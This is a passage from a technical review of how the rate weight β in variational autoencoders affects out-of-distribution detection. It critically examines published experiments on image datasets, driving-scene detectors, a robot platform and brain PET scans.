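| 1 | $-D-100R$, divided by 100 | +0.44 | −0.12 |

Almost all of the change comes from the score. Returning the model trained with β = 100 to its original noise variance brings the rough data's deficit back to 49.0 nats and the average ID score back to −1.25. Applying the weight only to the ordinary model's score produces the same gaps as applying it to both training and the score. Training with the higher weight only reduces the variance that the latent variable adds in the wide direction, from 3.99 to 3.

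The method of estimating the likelihood also affects the scores. An encoder trained with β = 100 produces distributions far too wide for a noise variance of 0.01. With this encoder and noise variance, the average ELBO on the ID data is −48.4 nats, while the exact log-likelihood is −1.25 nats. An experimenter who switches back to the unweighted ELBO after training may therefore be measuring mainly how poorly the encoder fits the noise variance.

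In deep networks, the training weight has effects that rescoring cannot undo. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent variables on MNIST at fixed noise variances, then adjusted only the noise variance to maximise the ELBO on the training images:

| Noise variance in training | ELBO before adjustment | ELBO after adjustment | Rate | Collapsed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1,450 | −1,098 | 29 | 90% |
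| 1 | −1,022 | −1,018 | 125 | 27% |
| 0.1 | −3,697 | −1,191 | 369 | 3% |

For the model trained with a noise variance of 10, the adjustment recovered 352 nats, but the result was still 80 nats worse than that of the model trained with a variance of 1. The networks trained with the higher variance had learned a poorer representation, and changing the noise variance could not restore the missing information.

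For anomaly detection, Park and colleagues let β go to infinity, drop the decoder, and train an encoder only to match the prior on normal data. The anomaly score is the rate, averaged over several passes with random parts of the network switched off. They argue that the rate then tracks the negative log-likelihood, since the distortion should be constant when the codes carry no information. But an encoder that outputs the prior for every input would minimise this objective perfectly and score zero on normal and anomalous data alike. The method can work only if the trained encoder departs from the prior on unfamiliar inputs, which the objective does not require.

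## Experiments on the latent penalty and separation

In the linear VAE, a heavier weight on the rate makes some unfamiliar data harder to detect and never corrects the reversal for plainer data. Deep VAEs may behave differently, and two early experiments on images seem to contradict each other. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, reported that training with β = 0.1 fixed a failing detector. Xiao and colleagues (2020) varied β across a hundredfold range and saw little change in likelihood AUROC.

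### A reported repair with β = 0.1

Choi and colleagues first trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST with β = 1. It detected OOD images poorly, although the same architecture did well after training on MNIST. The model reconstructed clothes properly, but its reconstructions of digits were barely recognisable. The two test sets still had similar distortions, and therefore similar likelihoods, because distortion makes up most of the likelihood score.

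The decoder may explain how good and bad reconstructions can have the same distortion. It was a Bernoulli decoder, which outputs a single probability $p$ for each pixel. If a grey value enters the formula as a fraction $x$ between 0 and 1, the pixel adds $-x\log p-(1-x)\log(1-p)$ nats to the distortion. A black or white pixel can add almost nothing, but a mid-grey one adds 0.69 nats even when the decoder predicts it exactly. Two hundred perfectly predicted mid-grey pixels therefore add 139 nats. A digit reaches about the same total if the decoder gives 60 of its white pixels a probability of only 0.1. Clothes contain far more grey than digits do, so even a perfect reconstruction of them has a higher distortion. Choi and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and it would not apply if they had first converted every pixel to pure black or white.

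They then retrained with β = 0.1, and the resulting higher rates seemed to them a more useful signal than the total pixel distortion. They concluded that retraining fixed the detector, but they give no AUROCs from before and after the change. Their only AUROCs for VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST come without a value of β:

| OOD data | Likelihood | Rate | Ensemble of five VAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.423 | 0.871 | 0.766 |
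| Omniglot (characters from many alphabets) | 0.568 | 0.832 | 0.796 |
| NotMNIST | 0.920 | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mirrored | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.624 |
| Fashion-MNIST, upside down | 0.668 | 0.586 | 0.740 |

These figures may come from the retrained models, because Choi and colleagues write that the early VAE did badly on all OOD datasets, whereas here detection by likelihood reaches 0.920 on NotMNIST and 1 on two kinds of random noise. If so, MNIST images still tended to get higher likelihoods than clothes after retraining, and only the rate and the ensemble score detected them. If the figures come from models with β = 1 instead, the paper gives no numbers for the retrained models. Either way, the figures do not show that β = 0.1 fixed detection by likelihood.

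### A sweep from 0.1 to 10

Xiao and colleagues trained VAEs with 100 latent variables on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, setting β to 0.1, 0.5, 5 and 10. They estimated likelihoods with the importance-weighted bound, which does not contain β, so β was used only in training. The table includes their ordinary VAE as the column for β = 1.

| ID / OOD | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
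| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.201 | 0.231 | 0.225 |
| Fashion-MNIST / KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.704 | 0.679 | 0.731 | 0.696 | 0.698 |
| Fashion-MNIST / NotMNIST | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.943 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.193 | 0.194 | 0.153 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.499 | 0.477 | 0.465 | 0.528 | 0.462 |
| CIFAR-10 / single-colour images | 0.319 | 0.279 | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.284 |

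No pair shows a steady trend, and the two classic reversals remain at every β. With 5,000 images from each dataset, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.2 is about 0.004, so the choice of test images alone is unlikely to explain the differences between columns. But separately trained networks also differ, and Xiao and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their plot of the ordinary VAE's results gives 0.165 for MNIST and 0.161 for SVHN, while their main table gives 0.201 and 0.193. They do not explain these gaps, which are about as large as many of the differences between values of β.

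The AUROC for MNIST varied more with the network's size than with β. The AUROC ranged from 0.110 to 0.237 across networks with between a quarter and four times the usual number of convolution channels. Changing the score had a far larger effect than either. With the paper's likelihood regret score, which measures how much refitting the encoder to one image improves that image's likelihood, the AUROC was at least 0.948 on MNIST and 0.835 on SVHN at every β.

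These AUROCs also give some idea of the overlap, which Xiao and colleagues did not measure. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the lowest and highest AUROCs for MNIST, 0.154 and 0.231, would correspond to overlap coefficients of 0.47 and 0.60, so the better AUROC would go with the greater overlap. This is because the OOD scores in a reversed pair start on the wrong side of the ID scores and must pass through them to separate on the expected side. A change in training could therefore increase the overlap and still bring the model closer to detecting OOD data.

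### What could explain the disagreement

The two experiments differ in much more than their values of β:

| | 2018 experiment | 2020 sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder output for each pixel | One probability | A probability for each of 256 values |
| Prior | Flexible and learned | Gaussian |
| Image size | 28 by 28 | 32 by 32 |
| Training on Fashion-MNIST | 5,000 steps | 100 passes, about 94,000 steps |
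| Scores | Likelihood, rate, ensemble | Likelihood, likelihood regret |
| Values of β | 1 and 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 |
| Likelihood AUROC for MNIST | 0.423 (β not given) | 0.154 to 0.231 |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the same scores are compared. Both teams found a likelihood AUROC below 0.5 for MNIST, and Xiao and colleagues did not test the rate or the ensemble score, which worked for Choi and colleagues. The claims conflict only if "fixed" refers to the likelihood of a single model, and Choi and colleagues give no evidence for that claim.

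β alone cannot explain the gap between 0.423 and the values in the sweep, because the sweep includes whichever weight produced the 0.423, with an AUROC of about 0.2. The decoder is a plausible cause. A decoder with 256 outputs per pixel can predict a grey value with near certainty, so its reconstruction loss on grey pixels can approach zero. The two decoders also measure distortion differently, so the same β has a different effect with each. Xiao and colleagues do not report rates or distortions for each β, so it is unclear how much their codes changed across the sweep.

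The length of training could also matter. After 5,000 steps a VAE may still be far from its best solution, and the weight on the rate may affect how quickly the encoder becomes useful, so a difference between β = 1 and β = 0.1 at that stage could shrink with more training. The prior is less likely to explain the likelihoods, since Choi and colleagues saw no significant difference between their flexible prior and a simpler mixture. But they do not report a comparison with a single fixed Gaussian.

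The two experiments are several years old and used small convolutional networks. In 2026, Senellart and colleagues compared β = 1 with β = 50 on brain scans while studying the conflict between reconstruction and detection. This comparison includes no other β sweeps from 2025 or 2026, so a newer one may have settled the question.

### The rate as a score

Using the rate alone as a score corresponds to letting $\beta \to \infty$ in $-D-\beta R$ after training. Such a detector rejects inputs with high rates, on the assumption that an encoder gives unfamiliar images codes that are unusually precise or far from the prior.

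In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the rate did much better than the likelihood on MNIST and Omniglot. Its AUROC of 0.871 for MNIST means that the rates of clothes and digits overlapped by at most 0.51, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. The rate also resisted an attack that altered inputs to raise their likelihood, with an AUROC of 1 compared with 0.001 for the likelihood. Choi and colleagues explain that the alterations mainly reduce the distortion, because it is the larger part of the likelihood.

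The rate did worse than the likelihood on mirrored and upside-down images of both clothes and digits. The gap was larger for digits, where the AUROC for mirrored images was 0.600 with the rate and 0.841 with the likelihood. Choi and colleagues also compared this rate with that of a classifier that has a similar latent bottleneck, and concluded that codes learned by generating images are more useful for detection than codes learned by classifying them. Their results support this for MNIST but not for Fashion-MNIST, where the classifier's rate had the higher AUROC on four of seven datasets, including MNIST (0.941 against 0.871).

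The rate can have a good AUROC even when the likelihood has a bad one, because the distortion can outweigh the rate. In the ordinary VAE of Xiao and colleagues, clothes averaged 3.20 bits per dimension and digits 2.18, a difference of 724 nats per image in favour of the digits. To cancel this advantage, the rate would have to be 7.2 nats higher for digits than for clothes in each of the 100 latent variables, which is the increase produced by moving every encoder mean from 0 to 3.8. A difference of a few nats in the total rate could separate the two datasets if rates varied little within each, but it would hardly affect their likelihoods.

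Nothing in training guarantees that OOD rates will be higher, though. Park and colleagues use an identity that splits the average rate over a dataset into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x)]=I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the average of the encoder's distributions over the dataset, and the mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information a code carries about which image it came from. The identity also holds for OOD data with the same encoder. OOD images therefore have a higher average rate only if their codes are more distinct from one another or, as a group, lie further from the prior, and plain images could easily meet neither condition.

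The linear VAE with two directions shows this. An input's rate grows with the square of its coordinate in each direction that a latent variable encodes. When $\beta s^2$ is between 0.01 and 4, only the wide direction has an active latent variable. The simple and rough OOD data both vary less in that direction than the ID data, so their rates tend to be lower. The rate has an AUROC of 0.22 for the simple data and 0.30 for the rough data, regardless of $\beta$ within this range.

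Lowering $\beta s^2$ to 0.001 activates a second latent variable, which encodes the narrow direction. The AUROC for the rough data rises to 0.91, because the rate now reflects their excessive variation in that direction. For the simple data it falls to 0.10. The exact likelihood gives the same AUROCs. The example supports the view of Choi and colleagues that a lighter penalty can make the rate more informative, but it makes only data that vary too much easier to detect, and simple data become harder to detect.

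Choi and colleagues combined this score with a training weight of 0.1, and Park and colleagues combined it with an infinite weight. They chose different weights because they explain the signal differently. Choi and colleagues attribute it to codes that carry a lot of information, while Park and colleagues attribute it to an encoder whose output fails to match the prior on inputs it has not seen.

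### Detectors for changed driving scenes

Researchers working on cyber-physical systems, such as cars and robots, have used the rate with values of β slightly above 1. Their detectors check camera images for conditions outside the training data, such as heavier rain, so that the vehicle can switch from a neural network to a safer system. The researchers hope that a larger β will "disentangle" the latent variables, so that each one follows a single feature such as rain or brightness. A detector could then use only the relevant variables.

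Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020) used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 annotated driving scenes, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*. For each condition, they trained VAEs on 1,000 images that shared one value, such as daylight. They tried β from 1.0 to 1.9 with 5, 10, 20 or 30 latent variables, and shortlisted the models with the lowest weighted loss. From these they selected for a low average rate and a large reconstruction error on validation images, which included the changed condition.

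They then looked for the single latent variable whose average rate differed most between training and validation images. They used that variable's rate alone as the score and set the threshold between the 70th and 92nd percentiles of its values on the training images.

| Condition | β | False alarms | OOD images detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night instead of day | 1.8 | 1% | 95% |
| Heavy instead of light traffic | 1.6 | 10% | 74% |
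| Pedestrians instead of none | 1.8 | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage is based on 100 images. The low false alarm rates are suspicious, because the threshold for night images was the 75th percentile of the training rates. That threshold should have flagged about 25 of 100 new daylight images, but it flagged only one. The daylight test images probably resembled one another and were not a fair sample of the training conditions.

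The detectors for traffic and pedestrians used the same training and test images. Every OOD image had both heavy traffic and pedestrians, so detecting all of them with the "pedestrian" variable does not show that this variable responds to pedestrians. None of the VAEs could reconstruct pedestrians either. Sundar and colleagues also describe the traffic model inconsistently. They say they selected β = 1.8 with five latent variables, but the detector uses the fifteenth variable, which only a larger model could have.

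The night detector also had an advantage that detectors normally lack, because its designers used night images to help choose the latent variable and the threshold. The result shows that some variable in the encoder responded to darkness, but it doesn't show that the model would detect a change nobody had anticipated.

In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem when they chose the latent variables. They trained on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, with rain and brightness between 0 and 50%. They selected β and the number of latent variables using the mutual information gap, a measure of disentanglement. For each feature, the gap is the difference between the information that the most informative and second most informative latent variables carry about it, divided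 by the feature's entropy. A value of 1 means that one variable captures the feature completely and no other variable carries any information about it.

A search over 360 combinations gave β = 1.4 and 30 latent variables, as did a faster search that used earlier results to guide later trials. But the highest gap in either search was 0.0018, so by this measure the features were barely disentangled.

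Next, they measured how strongly each variable's rate changed from one image to the next in training scenes with varying rain or brightness. They kept the five variables for which these changes varied most from scene to scene, and the score was the average rate of those five. To turn scores into alarms, the detector compares each image with 2,000 ID images held back for calibration. The $p$-value of an image is the share of calibration images with a score at least as high. Over a window of 20 images, the detector then computes

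$$M_t=\int_0^1\prod_{i=t-19}^{t}\varepsilon\,p_i^{\varepsilon-1}\,d\varepsilon ,$$

which becomes very large if small $p$-values keep occurring. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, for example, a $p$-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The alarm sounds when a running total based on $\log M_t$ crosses a threshold. This makes the task easier than judging single images, at the price of a delay that averaged 12.6 images, or about a second.

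In the simulator, the detector raised an alarm in each of four changed scenes: heavier rain, greater brightness, both together, and an unfamiliar road. Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried the method on nuImages, a set of real driving photographs, with β = 1.1 and four selected variables. It detected 65 of 70 OOD images, and the five it missed came at the start of the sequence, before the window reflected the change. The ID test had only 30 images.

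In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) put a detector of this type on a small wheeled robot. They took β = 1.4 and 30 latent variables from the earlier work and did not search for better values. The robot drove towards an obstacle 40 times and avoided a collision in 35 of those runs. In the other five, the detector also gave a high score to an image taken before the impact, but it finished the calculation too late for the robot to stop.

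The threshold was the 80th percentile of ID scores, so about one in five ID images would trigger an emergency stop. The detector processed about seven images per run. If their scores were independent, 79% of runs on a clear road would include at least one false alarm. All 40 runs had an obstacle, so the 87.5% success rate does not measure how often the robot would stop without one.

### Whether β, the latent variables or the score made the difference

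The driving detectors change β, select a subset of the latent variables, and use a score based on the rate. Simulator results from Ramakrishna and colleagues partly separate the effect of changing β from that of selecting latent variables. F1 combines precision and recall into one percentage, and minimum sensitivity is the lower of the detector's results on the rain and brightness scenes.

| β | Latent variables | Used in the score | F1 | Minimum sensitivity |
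|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | All | 85.9 | 73 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 5 | 95.8 | 63 |
| 1.2 | 30 | All | 89.7 | 53 |
| 1.2 | 30 | 5 | 94.9 | 71 |
| 1.4 | 30 | 5 | 97.0 | 96 |
| 1.0 | 40 | All | 69.0 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 5 | 84.7 | 54 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 5 | 80.8 | 35 |

The choice of latent variables affected F1 much more than β did. Computing the score from five selected latent variables instead of all of them raised F1 by 5 to 16 points with β unchanged, and increasing the number of latent variables in the model from 30 to 40 at β = 1.0 lowered it by 11 points. Raising β from 1.0 to 1.4 added about one point when the model had 30 latent variables and the score used five.

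Minimum sensitivity is better evidence that raising β helps, since it rises from 63 to 71 to 96 as β goes from 1.0 to 1.4. But with 40 latent variables, it falls from 54 at β = 1.0 to 35 at β = 1.5. Each setting had one trained network, and the measure is based on two short scenes, so the rise could be due to chance variation in training. It is also unclear what the measure means, because Ramakrishna and colleagues swap the formulas for precision and recall. The swap doesn't affect F1, but a "sensitivity" calculated with their recall formula would actually be precision.

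The methods used to choose β do not provide independent evidence for values above 1. A search for the lowest weighted loss, $D+\beta R$, should always return the smallest β available, because the rate $R$ cannot be negative. When Ramakrishna and colleagues used this criterion, both the exhaustive and the guided search returned 1.0, the bottom of their range. Sundar and colleagues instead preferred a low average rate, which favors a larger β because a heavier penalty lowers the rate. This may be the only reason they arrived at values of 1.6 and 1.8, close to the top of their range.

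How much the score contributes remains untested. Ramakrishna and colleagues compared their detector with one based on reconstruction error, but the latter used a VAE with β = 1 and 1,024 latent variables. They did not compute a likelihood score for the network with β = 1.4, so their results cannot show whether the rate worked better than the likelihood would have.

The selection of variables may not carry over to other data either. When Feng and colleagues trained the same architecture on a different dataset, a variable that had been among the most informative no longer was. They add that designers cannot control which variable responds to which kind of change. The variables therefore have to be selected again for each new training set, and a change that nobody considered during the selection could affect one of the discarded variables.

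### What a decisive sweep would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would vary only the β used in training. The architecture, decoder, prior, number of latent variables, image processing and learning schedule would stay the same, and each network would train until its own objective stopped improving. A Gaussian decoder's noise variance would have to be either fixed in every run or learned in every run. The experiment should cover values of β up to the point where the latent variables collapse, and report the rate and distortion of ID and OOD data at each value so that readers can see how much the codes changed.

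The experimenter would then need to score every network with the same unweighted likelihood on the same images. An encoder trained with a different β can make the bound loose, so the experimenter should keep adding importance samples until AUROC stops changing. Reporting the overlap coefficient alongside AUROC would show whether the score distributions of a reversed pair were moving towards separation or only becoming more alike.

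The experiments need several networks for each β. The unexplained gaps in the results of Xiao and colleagues make it plausible that AUROC varies between runs at the same β with a standard deviation of 0.03. If it does, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 between two values of β would require about 16 runs at each.

The sweep should also include pairs that likelihood already separates well. With SVHN as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the ordinary VAE of Xiao and colleagues had a likelihood AUROC of 0.982. A heavier penalty might lower the AUROC on such pairs by causing the model to treat fine detail as noise, as happens with the rough data in the linear model.

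To find out where the driving detectors' gains come from, one could score each of these networks by likelihood, by distortion, by the rate of all latent variables, and by the rate of a few variables selected without OOD images. Comparing the last score with that of a random selection of the same size would show whether careful selection helps or whether using fewer variables is enough.

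## The trade-off between data fit and separation

A weight on the rate could improve separation and still be a poor choice if it made the model fit in-distribution data much worse. A trade-off between fit and detection can mean that reweighting lowers the ELBO, that models with higher likelihoods are worse detectors, or that models with better reconstructions are worse detectors. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't carry over to the others. For example, the VAE that Alemi and colleagues trained with β = 0.1 reconstructed digits almost perfectly, but its ELBO was far lower than with β = 1.

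### What reweighting costs in ELBO

With β = 1, training maximises the ELBO itself. A model trained with any other weight can at best equal it on the training data, provided that training finds the best solution in each case. There is also a limit to how much ELBO the reweighted model can lose. Let $D_1$ and $R_1$ be the average distortion and rate of the best model at β = 1, and $D_\beta$ and $R_\beta$ those of the best model at another weight. Since the second model minimises $D+\beta R$, we know that $D_\beta+\beta R_\beta\le D_1+\beta R_1$. Rearranging gives

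$$0\;\le\;(D_\beta+R_\beta)-(D_1+R_1)\;\le\;(\beta-1)(R_1-R_\beta).$$

The middle expression is the loss in ELBO. A heavier penalty can therefore cost at most β − 1 nats for each nat of rate that the model gives up, and a model that had a low rate to begin with has little to lose. The MNIST models of Alemi and colleagues, which share one architecture, stay within this limit:

| β | Rate | Distortion | ELBO | Loss compared with β = 1 | Largest possible loss |
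|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | 81 | 135 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | 48 | 97 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Reweighting the penalty lowers the ELBO here, but by very different amounts. Making the penalty slightly heavier erased the information in the codes and lowered the ELBO by 0.3 nats, whereas making it ten times lighter lowered it by 81 nats.

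Most of the loss at β = 0.1 comes from codes that don't match the prior. The best of 209 runs on MNIST reached an ELBO of −80.2 nats, so the entropy of these black-and-white digits is at most about 80 nats, and no code can carry more information about a digit than that. The model's rate is 156 nats, so at least 76 nats of it must be mismatch between the prior and the overall distribution of codes. The model also generates poor images when sampling from its prior, which fits that explanation. Alemi and colleagues also blame the limited flexibility of current priors, and say that a powerful enough model could in principle reach high rates without losing any ELBO.

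A heavier penalty worsens the data fit more when the decoder is simple. The autoregressive decoder of these MNIST models hardly needs the code. A decoder that predicts each pixel separately relies on the code for all dependence between pixels, and Alemi and colleagues found that such decoders consistently did badly at the lowest rates. Most OOD experiments use VAEs with this simpler kind of decoder. Even the linear VAE, which has only two directions, lost 1.8 nats when the noise variance rose from 0.01 to 1.

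The inequality applies to training data and may not hold for held-out data. If a network has overfitted, a weight other than 1 might improve its ELBO on new images. A fall in ELBO may also overstate the fall in likelihood, because an encoder trained with such a weight can loosen the bound.

### Nearly equal ELBOs with very different codes

On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, Alemi and colleagues found 14 models with negative ELBOs below 91.2 nats. The best was 90.37, so all 14 were within 0.83 nats of each other. Their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats, a factor of almost 1,500. Some models' codes carried almost no information about the image and others carried several nats, yet their ELBOs were nearly the same.

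If the decoder is powerful enough, moving a nat of information from the code to the decoder's predictions doesn't change the sum of rate and distortion. However, the 14 models may differ in architecture as well as β, since the Omniglot runs varied both. The result therefore shows that models with similar fit can have very different codes, but it doesn't show that one can change β in a given network without worsening the fit.

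An artificial example in the same paper shows this more clearly. The data come from a hidden binary variable, which is 1 with probability 0.7, plus noise. An observation carries 0.5 nats of information about the hidden variable. A very flexible VAE trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution but ignored its latent variable, with a rate of 0.0002 nats. Alemi and colleagues then trained the same model to minimise $D+|\sigma-R|$, which penalises any departure from a target rate $\sigma$. With a target of 0.5, the rate was 0.4999, and the model again reproduced the data distribution, but its latent variable now reflected the hidden variable. Dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same results.

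This freedom helps OOD detection only if the score uses the codes. Both versions of the artificial model learned the same density, so their likelihoods would rank inputs nearly the same way, however different their codes are. A detector based on the rate could behave quite differently in the two models. The Omniglot models are less clear, because two models can have the same average likelihood on ID images and still disagree about OOD images. Alemi and colleagues did not test any OOD data, so their experiments don't show whether the models with richer codes would have separated OOD images from ID images better.

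### Likelihood and detection across model families

Xiao and colleagues trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, and their comparison makes it seem plausible that better likelihoods lead to worse out-of-distribution detection. The table gives average bits per dimension.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Random noise | SVHN's advantage over CIFAR-10 | Noise's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 4.12 | 3.63 | 5.98 | 0.49 | 1.86 |
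| Glow | 4.05 | 2.65 | 9.38 | 1.40 | 5.33 |
| PixelCNN | 3.57 | 2.39 | 10.17 | 1.18 | 6.60 |

The VAE fits CIFAR-10 worst and has the smallest reversal, but PixelCNN fits much better than Glow and has a smaller reversal. Between the VAE and Glow, the fit to CIFAR-10 improves by only 0.07 bits per dimension while the score of SVHN improves by 0.98, so better fit explains hardly any of the wider reversal. Among the models trained on Fashion-MNIST, better fit doesn't consistently accompany a larger reversal either. Glow fits Fashion-MNIST slightly worse than the VAE does, at 3.25 against 3.20, yet MNIST's advantage is larger under Glow, at 1.15 against 1.02.

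Random noise, by contrast, scores much further below CIFAR-10 under Glow and PixelCNN than under the VAE, so the VAE's likelihoods are closer together on both sides of CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Glow and PixelCNN are built to model every pixel, whereas the VAE's narrow code discards some information. That difference would come from how the models work rather than how well they fit the data.

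The comparison has other weaknesses as evidence about cause and effect. It includes only three models, and they differ in nearly every way. If the VAE's encoder approximates the posterior worse for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, the VAE's likelihood estimates understate the reversal. Average differences also don't measure the spread of the scores, which AUROC and the overlap coefficient depend on.

### The size of the network

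Varying the size of one kind of model removes some of these differences. The table gives fuller results from the experiment in which Xiao and colleagues changed the number of convolution channels in their VAE. Each column heading gives the number of channels as a multiple of the usual number. All rows except the last give the AUROC of the likelihood.

| ID / OOD | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
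| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.125 | 0.237 |
| Fashion-MNIST / KMNIST | 0.608 | 0.650 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.198 | 0.176 | 0.193 | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.455 | 0.445 | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.475 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN, likelihood regret | 0.868 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.814 | 0.790 |

On Fashion-MNIST, larger networks mostly detected KMNIST better, but on CIFAR-10 their likelihood AUROC for SVHN stayed near 0.2. Xiao and colleagues observe that the large networks overfitted CIFAR-10 and had a worse likelihood on test images than the standard network. If worse fit improved detection, the AUROC should have risen. Detection with likelihood regret got worse, perhaps because an overfitted encoder leaves room for improvement on any new image, including ID ones.

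Still, the experiment is inconclusive. Xiao and colleagues do not report the test likelihood at each size, so readers cannot plot AUROC against fit. Changing the size also affects more than fit, including how closely the encoder can approximate the posterior and how easily the network memorises its training images. And with only one network per size, some of the variation in the MNIST row is probably due to chance.

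### A better likelihood with a smaller reversal

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) ran a more direct test in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*. They trained autoregressive models on Fashion-MNIST and limited how much of the image each could use to predict a pixel. With a horizon of $h$, a model uses only earlier pixels at most $h$ rows above that pixel and $h$ columns to either side. A longer horizon lets the model use larger structures, and the full PixelCNN in the last row of the table can use all earlier pixels.

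| Horizon | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | KMNIST | MNIST's advantage | KMNIST's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 1.54 | 2.54 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 1.48 | 2.43 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 1.49 | 2.44 | 1.40 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2.88 | 1.50 | 2.46 | 1.38 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2.88 | 1.51 | 2.47 | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| Full model | 2.78 | 1.50 | 2.48 | 1.28 | 0.30 |

The reversal narrows at every step as the fit improves. Extending the horizon from one pixel to two raises the likelihoods on all three datasets, most of all for images of clothes. Beyond two pixels, the likelihoods of the OOD images fall slightly. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger structures are specific to the training data.

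The results on CIFAR-10 agree. Going from a horizon of three to the full model improves the CIFAR-10 score from 3.25 to 3.12 bits per dimension, about 400 bits per image, while the SVHN score stays at 2.13. CelebA gets a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 in both models, as expected, and the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.21 bits per dimension.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that better likelihoods bring worse detection. The effect on detection depends on which images gain most from an improvement. If a change teaches the model more about textures and edges, which all images share, OOD images may gain as much as ID images or more. If it teaches the model about shapes specific to the ID data, such as the shape of a coat, ID images gain more. Either change can improve average fit, so average fit does not show which one occurred.

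However, the improvement is small compared with the remaining gap. Under the full model, MNIST still scores 1.28 bits per dimension better than Fashion-MNIST (1.50 against 2.78). If MNIST stayed at 1.50, Fashion-MNIST would have to fall below that to score better, and the entropy of the clothing images may well make this impossible. The full model also has a different stack of layers from the restricted ones, so the last row is a less clean comparison than the five above it.

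### Reconstruction and detection in brain scans

Most evidence that better reconstruction worsens detection comes from medical images. Senellart and colleagues trained β-VAEs on 545 three-dimensional PET scans of 302 healthy people. The scans show how much glucose each part of the brain takes up, and uptake falls in the regions that Alzheimer's disease affects. Given a patient's scan, the VAE should output a healthy version of it, so that the difference between the two marks the diseased regions.

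No one has a healthy version of a patient's scan to compare the output with, so Senellart and colleagues simulated milder and more severe disease by lowering the uptake in the relevant regions of healthy scans. The anomaly score of each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is the difference between scan and reconstruction, standardised by the mean and standard deviation of that difference in healthy validation scans. They measured how well the scores detected the altered voxels by average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve.

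They first tried 12 combinations of β (0.1, 1, 10 and 100) and the number of latent variables (20, 64 and 256), with five random seeds for each. Models with a light penalty and many latent variables reconstructed healthy scans best and detected lesions worst. They then compared several ways of training with 64 latent variables. The table gives mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000. For lesioned scans, this is the error between the model's output and the original healthy scan.

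| Training | Error, healthy scans | Error, mild lesions | Average precision, mild (%) | Average precision, severe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.14 | 1.66 | 48 | 79 |
| β = 10 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 51 | 81 |
| β = 30 | 1.24 | 1.70 | 53 | 80 |
| β = 50 | 1.26 | 1.72 | 56 | 82 |
| β up to 30, cyclical | 1.20 | 1.61 | 56 | 83 |
| β up to 50, cyclical | 1.22 | 1.64 | 56 | 83 |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 1.57 | 56 | 85 |

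As β increased from 1 to 50, the error on healthy scans rose by about a tenth, and average precision on mild lesions rose from 48% to 56%. The standard deviation of average precision over five training splits was 3 points at both values of β, so the gain is about four times its standard error. However, splits that share most of their training scans are not fully independent. The gain on severe lesions was 3 points and is much less certain.

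Senellart and colleagues also report the ratio of the error on lesioned scans to the error on healthy ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that the lesion did not affect the output. For mild lesions the ratio improved from 1.48 to 1.37, but only because the error on healthy scans rose. The error on lesioned scans also rose, from 1.66 to 1.72. A heavier constant penalty therefore did not make the model better at restoring healthy tissue. Average precision may have improved because standardising the differences discounts errors that the model makes on every scan, while lesions still stand out.

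The other two training methods did bring the outputs closer to the healthy originals. Cyclical weighting divides training into three cycles. Each starts with β = 0, so that the model learns to reconstruct well, then raises β to a maximum of 30 or 50 to regularize the latent codes. With a maximum of 30, the error on healthy scans was 1.20 and average precision on mild lesions was 56%. Interpolating between the constant-β models suggests that one with the same error would reach about 52%.

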